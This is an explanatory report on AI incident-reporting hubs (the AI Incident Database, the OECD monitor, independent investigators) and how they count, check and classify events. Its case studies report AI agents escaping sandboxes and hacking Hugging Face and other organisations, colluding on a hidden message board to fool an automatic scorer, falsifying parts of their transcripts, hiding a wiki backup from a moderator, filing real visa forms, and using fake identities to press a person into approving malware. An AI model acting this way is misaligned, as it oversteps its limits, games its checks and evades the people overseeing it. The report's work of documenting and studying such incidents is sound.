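# AI incident-reporting databases and hubs: coverage, speed and trust

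## What AI incident hubs are and why they multiplied in 2026

An AI incident hub is a channel that collects, checks and keeps reports of artificial intelligence systems causing harm, nearly causing it, or acting outside their instructions. Some hubs are public websites that anyone can search, while others pass companies' reports to regulators in confidence. They exist because real use reveals failures that developers did not think to test for before release. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of close calls, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. In the second half of 2026, companies, researchers and governments began separate efforts to improve reporting after a series of episodes in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) broke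 into computer systems that nobody had told them to touch.

### The basic terms

An *AI incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. In May 2026, for example, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, use the loose word "implicates" in their own definition and accept allegations of harm, so an entry does not settle who or what was at fault. They also record near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event only once it has caused injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collections with different definitions may hold different events.

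A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm or a loss of control but did not. For example, on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. A spam label stopped the tip from going further. If a detective had taken it seriously, it might have wasted investigators' time or done worse harm.

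NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines a *control incident* as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, whether or not harm follows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote this guidance with two security agencies ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI). An action that an attacker tricked the model into taking does not count as uninstructed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives a clear example of a control incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August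 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. An OECD-style count would probably leave this out, since nobody came to harm. The agencies also define a *control near-miss*, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A *capability finding* is evidence that a model can do something new or dangerous, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced one when it showed in testing, without harm to anyone, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. OpenAI (2026) cited this result in its first account of the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and concluded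 that the skill carried over from the test range to real systems. An incident can therefore also provide a capability finding.

### Who reports, and to whom

Hubs come in four kinds. *Public databases* cover a wide range of events and rely on others to notice them first. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accept reports from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead scans reputable news media. Researchers, who are among the main readers, have searched the databases for recurring types of harm and for gaps between the risks developers foresaw and the harm that followed.

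*Independent investigators* search for incidents themselves. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The developers are in effect the submitters, since they decide how much an investigator sees. They are also among the readers, as are governments. METR gives technical support to the European Union's AI Office, and the research lab Transluce took its evidence of an attempted hack directly to the Canadian government.

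*Developers' own pages* draw on records that outsiders don't have. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, which no outsider could have done without help. The company's staff write the entries, and anyone can read them. OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings on Hugging Face partly to help people who defend other networks. The weakness of these pages is that the developer chooses what to publish and when.

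*Government channels* pass developers' reports to officials. Some are compulsory, such as California's, and others are voluntary, such as the one the October federal guidance describes. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape.

Several kinds of hub can handle the same event. In 2026, two companies described the Hugging Face breach on their pages, outside investigators examined it, and it was reported to the EU's AI Office.

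### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Separately, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

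Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, a few days after detecting it, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, largely with the help of AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives that company's account. A security alert on 19 July flagged unusual activity, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not see the significance of this.

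California later sued over the breach, and its account is less flattering to OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, state lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it days later. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it notified Hugging Face. Both accounts come from parties to the lawsuit, and the date on which OpenAI knew what had happened remains in dispute, as does how long it took to disclose it.

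OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many had received tasks that the test's design had accidentally made impossible, and they worked together to fool the automatic scorer. Some joined the attack despite noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

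The three investigators disclosed several limits on their findings. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and nearly all the transcripts came from a single week in July, which left out most of the preceding two months. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* gives these restrictions more weight than the investigators do, and concludes that the full story may still be untold. The evidence on how the agents behaved during the attack is strong, but the investigation did not cover how OpenAI missed the earlier signs, so the public has mainly the company's account of that.

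### The disclosures that followed

Other cases became public over the next three months. The table lists the entries in the Associated Press timeline that involved an intrusion or a deception.

| Made public (2026) | What happened | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents break into Hugging Face (from 11 July) | Hugging Face; OpenAI identifies the agents as its own on 21 July |
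| 30 July | Anthropic models hack three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| 5 August | A Meta model reaches the internet during a test and hacks another company | Meta |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini hacks three companies during a test (May) | *The Wall Street Journal*, whose inquiry led Google to confirm it |
| 24 September | An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal (18 June) | Australia's prime minister |
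| 25 September | Agents try and fail to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office | Transluce |
| 28 September | Agents try and fail to hack Library and Archives Canada (28 May and 9 June) | Transluce |
| 9 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website (18 July) | Anthropic |
| 23 October | Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses fake identities to press a real person to approve malicious software during a UK government test (summer) | Anthropic |

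In five of these nine cases, someone other than the developer made the incident public: a victim, a newspaper, a head of government and, in two cases, the research lab Transluce. A news agency chose the nine cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep quiet. Transluce's two cases are also less certain than the rest, since the lab could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Still, the list explains why few people in late 2026 were content to rely on developers alone to report incidents.

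A shared collection makes it easier to see links between incidents. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, for example, all involved the same contractor, a security startup called Irregular, which was running the tests. Its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved a problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, METR asked AI companies to log such events systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. In October, soon after Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and on 16 October NIST and its partner agencies published their voluntary guidance. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. The company responded by pointing to the reports it had published and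 to a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Coverage, speed and checking

Unless they add staff, all these hubs must spend less time checking each report if they take in more reports or publish them sooner. Editors who together work *h* hours a day and promise to publish *n* reports within *D* days can spend at most *hD/n* hours on each, on average. For example, two editors who together work 15 hours a day, with 30 reports and a ten-day deadline, have five hours for each report. If the number of reports doubles or the deadline is halved, they have two and a half hours.

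The formula fits a sudden batch of reports best. When reports arrive at a steady rate, the rate alone determines the hours available for each, and a longer deadline adds no staff time. A longer deadline still helps, because much of checking is waiting for a company to answer or for records to arrive. The Hugging Face investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They returned a week later to clarify how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and again in mid-August because they had noted that the data was incomplete. Each visit improved the report but delayed its publication.

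Sidhu and colleagues describe the same pressure on government channels. Some researchers want the law to require reports of every incident and near miss, however minor, because events that look trivial individually may add up to something serious. This would create more work for those who file the reports and for the authorities that receive them, especially where an official must review each report by hand.

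Software can help a small staff get through more reports, but its output needs checking, as the Hugging Face case shows. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, as well as the messages. They wrote in their report that reading the transcripts by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. The team noticed no case of the model lying to them but was not confident that it would have caught one. The rogue agents had also falsified small parts of the record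 in about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated.

Publishing early risks getting details wrong, though in this case the problem was modest. In its first account, two days after its alert, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be after information on how the scorer worked. The central finding, that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, did not change. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July had a much larger gap, since it did not identify the attacker, but it was still useful because Hugging Face used it to tell users to replace their access tokens while the investigation was going on.

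OpenAI was slower to report the Medicare portal breach. According to Fischer and Presta, it told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

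## The case for public databases built from news reports

A database that relies on published sources could not have shortened the three-month delay before the public heard of the Medicare portal breach, because its editors must wait until someone makes an event public. But once a newspaper, court or town council has described an event, the editors need nobody's permission to record it. Anyone can propose it for the permanent record, and readers can open the source and judge it for themselves.

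### The argument for an open record

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 and still directs it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes, "Without tracking incidents, we cannot avoid them." He recalls that aviation and nuclear power were already recording their failures systematically, while AI companies had no "collective memory" of theirs and kept repeating the same mistakes.

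Aviation is the main precedent for AI incident databases. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its accidents and close calls. This is better evidence for keeping a shared record than for building one from news reports, because the aviation database draws on flight logs and expert investigations, which reporters seldom have.

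A second model comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. AIID numbers events for the same reason. In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that supported AIID in its early years, put the vulnerabilities list at more than 141,000 entries.

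The AI Incident Database's editors ask for doubtful cases on its About page: "When in doubt of whether an event qualifies as an incident, please submit it!" They hope to develop shared criteria by working through these cases. Anyone can search or download the whole collection, which includes the text of the sources alongside the editors' summaries. Outsiders can therefore catch errors, which they can't do when a company reports to a regulator in confidence.

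Open submission also brings in events that specialists might not think to look for. In mid-November 2026, the five newest reports on the AI Incident Database (AIID) home page concerned AI agents that tried to break into a research organisation's website, a doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon promoting a parasite remedy, a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, the unauthorised use of patient data in AI tools at a New York medical centre, and a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice-changing software. Few regulators, if any, would have a remit covering all five. Only the romance scam report came from a news organisation. The other four were notices from victims, their representatives or the bodies responsible, so "built from news reports" is a loose description of AIID.

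The AI Incident Database (AIID) is in demand. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counts more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and names central banks among those who rely on it. He also credits it with helping to lay the foundations of the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. This evidence does not show that reading an entry helped any company's engineers avoid a failure. McGregor is disappointed that companies and governments have not begun sharing their own incident data, which he attributes partly to companies' fear of lawsuits.

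### From a report to an incident number

AIID began as a spreadsheet, and McGregor first had to decide what to call its entries. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, explains that "accidents" and "failures" would have left out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do not describe events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too narrow. "Incident" covers both a bus that hits a wall and a voice-cloning scam in which the software works as the criminals want.

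Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how editors apply AIID's broad definition, which covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The current rules date from 1 October 2026. Editors decide whether an AI system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI can be one cause among several. If a company's AI project leaks employees' data only because of ordinary faults in access controls, the editors leave the case out because the AI didn't cause the leak.

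An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors count it if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would probably count, because a spam label stopped it rather than a safeguard in the model.

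A submitter fills in a form with the source's address, title, authors, publication date and full text. An editor then searches the existing entries for the event, using likely names, places and phrases. If an entry exists, the editor adds the source to it. If not, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link and a harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that the evidence is good enough to support an entry. If the source passes these checks, the editor creates an incident ID, the numbered record of the event. The record has a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems were involved.

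The Hugging Face breach shows the effect of these rules. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists it as Incident 1604 and dates it to the start of the intrusion, not to Hugging Face's announcement. Under the guide, OpenAI's August account, the outside investigators' report and California's lawsuit all belong to that entry because they concern the same event. The breach therefore has one incident ID, although several documents describe it.

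Atherton and McGregor keep four things apart:

- A *report* is a source document, and one incident can have many.
- An *incident* is the event itself, as the editors have bounded it.
- A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system, with similar causes and similar harm.
- An *issue* is a danger that has not yet led to a known event, such as a laboratory demonstration that a type of model is open to attack.

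McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the categories "issues" and "variants" after a backlog built up of submissions that did not qualify as incidents. They also noted that a single system can produce many incidents. A faulty facial recognition checkpoint, for instance, might misidentify thousands of travellers in the same way, and writing a full entry for each would take nearly all of the editors' time.

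These distinctions make up AIID's *unit of counting*, the rule for whether repeated or related events make one entry or many. Applying this rule takes judgement. Incident 1828 covers three separate events in which AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, interacted with the staff and website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Incidents 1515 and 1516 are separate entries, though both concern apparently AI-generated videos of Kosovo's diaspora voters at airports. One entry covers videos supporting the politician Albin Kurti, and the other covers videos opposing him. Under the guide, editors can also record a campaign and one of its episodes as two linked incidents when both are useful to readers.

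Since entries can rest on unproven allegations, editors mark contested claims with words such as "reportedly", and under the guide they may not guess which company's model was involved. Epoch AI, for example, did not name the models in its account because it had not verified which they were. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, editors can revise or remove the entry. An entry is thus reliable evidence that somebody made an allegation in public, but readers have to check the source to learn how well supported it is.

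The database also relies on a small number of people, even though anyone can submit an incident. The About page lists two incident editors, and its leaderboard credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from the next named person. The entries therefore reflect where Atherton looks, and he warns readers that a cluster from Kosovo came from his search of the local press.

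### What the editors learned from 750 incidents

AIID's rules were developed in response to cases that did not fit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the collection when it held just over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, and described four recurring problems.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, because many of the children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose between one entry for the scandal and a separate entry for each family.

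Other incidents recur so often that no database could record every case. A popular chatbot or translation service, for example, can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems are also hard to record individually, because investigators and reporters often describe them as a group, without the details needed to tell them apart.

The third problem concerns harm to society at large. Incident 348 records a claim that YouTube's recommendations showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. The editors thought the effect on public life was serious enough to include, though perhaps no single viewer was harmed.

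Finally, much of what an analyst would want to know is missing. Outsiders rarely learn how a system was configured, and the company itself may have kept no usable logs. Nobody can be certain that the AI caused an incident, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, so databases need methods that work under uncertainty. One of the two classification schemes they reviewed handles this by marking each suspected technical cause as known or potential. The other sorts types of harm, and its developers found that better instructions reduced disagreement among the people applying it but never eliminated it.

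AIID has grown since then. It had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to McGregor, and its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November. The October 2026 guide addresses many of the problems described in the 2024 paper. When an event has no clear date, editors now work down a fixed list of substitutes, starting with the first documented harm and ending with the date of the source. The main editing rules in 2024 did not explicitly cover uncertainty. Under the guide, editors match their wording to the evidence, stating a court's finding directly but describing the claims in a pending lawsuit as alleged.

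In 2024 AIID's editors chose to index cases of harm to society as incidents, but Atherton and McGregor now tell them to file a statistical pattern as an issue unless the source identifies particular events or a bounded episode. This makes incidents easier to compare, though it also removes some of the most widespread harms from the incident total. The guide still uses the term "issues", despite a plan to align it with the OECD's "hazards".

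### Choosing by hand and clustering by machine

Paeth and colleagues name two sister projects that index similar public reports by other means. The AIAAIC Repository is the closer of the two to AIID because people choose and write its entries by hand. It also includes controversies, so it can cover general criticism of a product before anyone has identified a harm, which AIID's guide would normally exclude. This makes the collection looser, since an entry may record a dispute rather than a harm. AIAAIC has also relied heavily on two people.

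The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software instead. It works in roughly five steps:

1. *Collecting.* A news intelligence platform called Event Registry gathers stories from news outlets around the world. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the volume at over 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page speaks of 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day.
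2. *Clustering.* Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into one "event", so that fifty newspapers covering one crash should produce a single candidate.
3. *Deciding.* An AI system tests the event against the OECD's definitions, which separate an incident, where harm has occurred, from a hazard, where it could. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, Event Registry handled detection and categorisation itself until November 2024.
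4. *Categorising.* The software assigns attributes such as country, economic sector, people affected, type of harm and severity.
5. *Publishing.* The entry appears with a title, date, country and summary, and it can rest on one article or several.

Readers can see part of the third step. The OECD monitor's entry on malicious code aimed at industrial control systems includes an explanation, labelled as AI-generated, that the event qualified because the use of AI had led directly to the disruption of critical infrastructure, making it more than a potential risk or an update to an earlier story. This is better than an unexplained label because readers can disagree with the reason. The OECD says the monitor's contents should not be reported as its official view.

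Automation produces a much larger collection. Around mid-September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times AIID's highest incident number two months later, but the two databases count different things. One OECD entry from that September reports a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security. AIID's editors would not give it an incident ID, since a warning is not an event in which AI did harm. Another reports that ClarityCheck, a face-search company, left more than nine million facial images in an unsecured database. AIID's current guide would probably exclude this too, if ordinary misconfiguration was the only cause.

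Human editors are not always consistent either. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a database exposure at a site called Moltbook that looks much like the ClarityCheck case. But AIID's editors can record their reasons for a borderline decision and revisit it, and the database has few enough entries for a person to read them all. Doing the same for AIM would take a large staff. AIM is therefore better for noticing that something has happened, while AIID is better for finding out what the sources establish about it.

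### Can software sort the reports as well as experts?

The volume of reports is pushing the hand-curated databases towards automation too. Software can also re-sort old entries whenever researchers devise a new classification, which makes data from different periods comparable, according to the AI Incident Database (AIID). MIT's AI Incident Tracker does this with AIID's reports, using a language model to label each incident by severity of harm, risk level under the European Union's AI Act, cause, broad domain of risk and narrower subdomain.

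MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of whether the models label incidents as well as people do. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents from the raw reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each rating. Eight models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, labelled the same incidents under the same instructions. The team compared the models' labels with the agreed answers, and the standard to reach was how closely the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion.

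For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The statistic weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. If one rater gives 2 and the other 3, the weight is 1; if they give 1 and 4, the weight is 9. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

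The experts' agreement with one another is conventionally rated fair on severity (κ = 0.31) and moderate on the AI Act's risk levels (κ = 0.56). Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, cause and domain at the first attempt, and those that fell short on subdomain did so by about one incident. The models did poorly on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight scored below zero.

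The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the models' AI Act ratings, especially the wrong ones, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

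These results are weaker than they first appear, as MIT partly acknowledges. The team wrote the clarifications using the same ten incidents it then used to measure the improvement, so the final score may not carry over to new cases. It plans to check this on a held-back set of human-reviewed incidents. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. A model that matched the agreed answer on eight of them could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

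The pilot compared the experts with each other but compared the models with the answer the experts settled on, which may explain some of the models' advantage on severity. If one expert rates a harm 1, the other rates it 3, and they settle on 2, each expert is closer to the settled answer than to the other expert. A model that answers 2 will then seem to outperform both.

The pilot supports using a good model to sort thousands of incidents into broad groups, where occasional errors matter less and the realistic alternative is no sorting at all. It gives much less support for relying on any single incident's severity score, since two informed people reading the same reports often disagreed about it. It also did not test the earlier decision of whether an event belongs in the database, because AIID's editors had already made that decision for all ten incidents.

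### Linking new reports to old incidents

Editors also have to decide whether a new report concerns an incident already in the database. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software for this on an October 2024 snapshot of AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their system turns the title and text of each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the existing incidents, then shows the editor a ranking of how closely they match the report.

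On 475 reports set aside for testing, the best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, leaving about nine reports for which an editor would have had to search further. A traditional method based on shared words reached 58.4%, and the best model reached 77.2% when given only titles. The researchers also trained the model on increasingly large sets of reports, added in date order, to imitate a growing database. The top-three figure rose from 92.1% with 571 training reports to 95.3% with 2,855, but fell to 88.3% at one point in between.

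The test was probably easier than real editing for two reasons. First, every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new event. Editors have to decide whether each submission describes a new event, and a ranked list has a top result even when no incident matches. Second, AIID's editors had written the incident summaries after reading reports on the same events, perhaps including some of the test reports, which would make the summaries and reports more alike than they would be when a new report arrives. Russo and colleagues did not try the system in AIID's live workflow, which they name as a next step.

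Even so, a short list of likely matches would save editors time at little risk, provided that a person still makes the decision. Atherton and McGregor's guide similarly tells editors to open the source before they publish rather than trust generated summaries or search results.

### Why pooled databases contain duplicates

The website ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records combined from seven international collections. Heute, an Austrian newspaper, reports that these include the OECD's monitor, AIID, the security database MITRE ATLAS, and collections on model misbehaviour and on invented material in court cases. City Update GmbH, a Düsseldorf company that develops AI products for businesses, runs the site. Each record points to an original source, and the site distinguishes companies' own statements from victims' reports and independent investigations. It also shows whether a problem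 has been fixed and offers a form for reporting new incidents confidentially.

Heute points out that 25,824 records do not mean 25,824 incidents, because several records can describe one event. If one collection holds 100 events and another holds 40, and 25 appear in both, the pooled site has 140 records but only 115 events. Overlap is likely because the collections draw on much of the same published material. For example, AIID has an entry on a bankruptcy filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. A collection of court cases would naturally include it, and so would a news monitor.

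Removing the duplicates takes more than matching titles, because the collections divide events differently. AIID has one number for the Hugging Face breach. A system that clusters news might create one entry when Hugging Face announced the break-in, another when OpenAI identified its agents, and a third when California sued, unless it recognised the later stories as updates. Three events at Epoch AI share a single AIID number but could be three records elsewhere. Merging the collections would mean choosing one unit of counting and applying it to every record, the same judgement AIID's editors make one report at a time. Software like that of Russo and colleagues could suggest which records to compare. Until someone does that work, the pooled site is useful for finding sources, but its total is a poor guide to how many incidents there have been.

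## The case for independent investigators and specialist ledgers

Independent investigators, unlike AIID's editors or the OECD's software, can find events that a developer missed or decided not to announce. A few other teams keep specialist ledgers of failures by AI agents. Neither group depends on the developer, so both can publish information the developer would rather keep quiet.

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach were less independent, because they saw OpenAI's internal records on OpenAI's terms. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal quoted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), said groups like METR have to weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing the access that makes their work possible. Investigators who work only from public traces don't face this tradeoff.

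### The wiki incident

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were searching the web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found thousands of recent edits on DSEWiki. The 25-year-old German-language site for programmers, which anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, published its report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki on 4 September.

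A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the wiki keeps a history of every edit longer than 64 characters, so the team could rebuild most of them. They counted about 17,000 agent posts on DSEWiki and roughly 1,000 more on other sites, under more than 3,700 names. They removed personal information from the reconstructed pages, put them online and invited others to check them. The programmer Simon Willison turned the data into a searchable database.

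Judging from the posts, the agents were working on timed web-research tasks, usually of five questions. One agent had more than 43 minutes to prepare between questions, but only 65 seconds to answer once the next one arrived. OpenAI had let the agents read the internet and blocked them from writing to it, but they found a way to write anyway. Because many agents received the same questions, those that had finished could leave answers for the rest, along with advice on getting around their restrictions. The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, and they don't know whether OpenAI was training the models or testing them.

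The first posts on DSEWiki date from 24 May. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed and cleared what looked like spam on 2 June, and there was a surge of about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup with a name that would put it near the end. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July.

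Several kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Neither clue would be enough alone, since anyone can choose a username and Azure has many other customers. Within minutes of an edit, OpenAI's own page-reading tool also usually visited the same page. The team thought it unlikely that an outside customer was running OpenAI's models, since six weeks of activity on that scale would have been expensive and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

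*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) credits the discovery to two outsiders searching the internet. This is true of the public discovery, but the moderator had seen the posts in June, and OpenAI's staff had apparently seen them too. The outsiders' main contribution was to recognise what the posts were and tell everyone else.

The independent researchers also left a more accurate record than the OECD's automated monitor, which created at least three entries that cover the episode. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) places its start in May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face, which the researchers believe a different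 group of agents carried out. Anyone relying on the monitor alone would misdate the episode's start by two or three years.

### What OpenAI knew, and what it promised

The Nightingale report dates OpenAI's knowledge to 21 June, when visitors using internet addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the wiki, browsing like people rather than programs. The agents stopped posting a day later, and the researchers' best guess is that OpenAI intervened.

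Reuters added accounts from sources in a story that NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said attempts to widen the company's internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers.

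OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face breach because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. In its public statement on 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" but, as Nolan notes, did not say what it had known or when. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked.

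These accounts are compatible if some staff saw the wiki in June and senior officials heard of it later. Nearly eleven weeks passed between the first visits from OpenAI's addresses and the Nightingale report. In that time, OpenAI published its August account of the Hugging Face breach without explicitly mentioning the wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said the company also refused to answer when he and Representative Greg Casar asked whether it knew of similar cases. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when.

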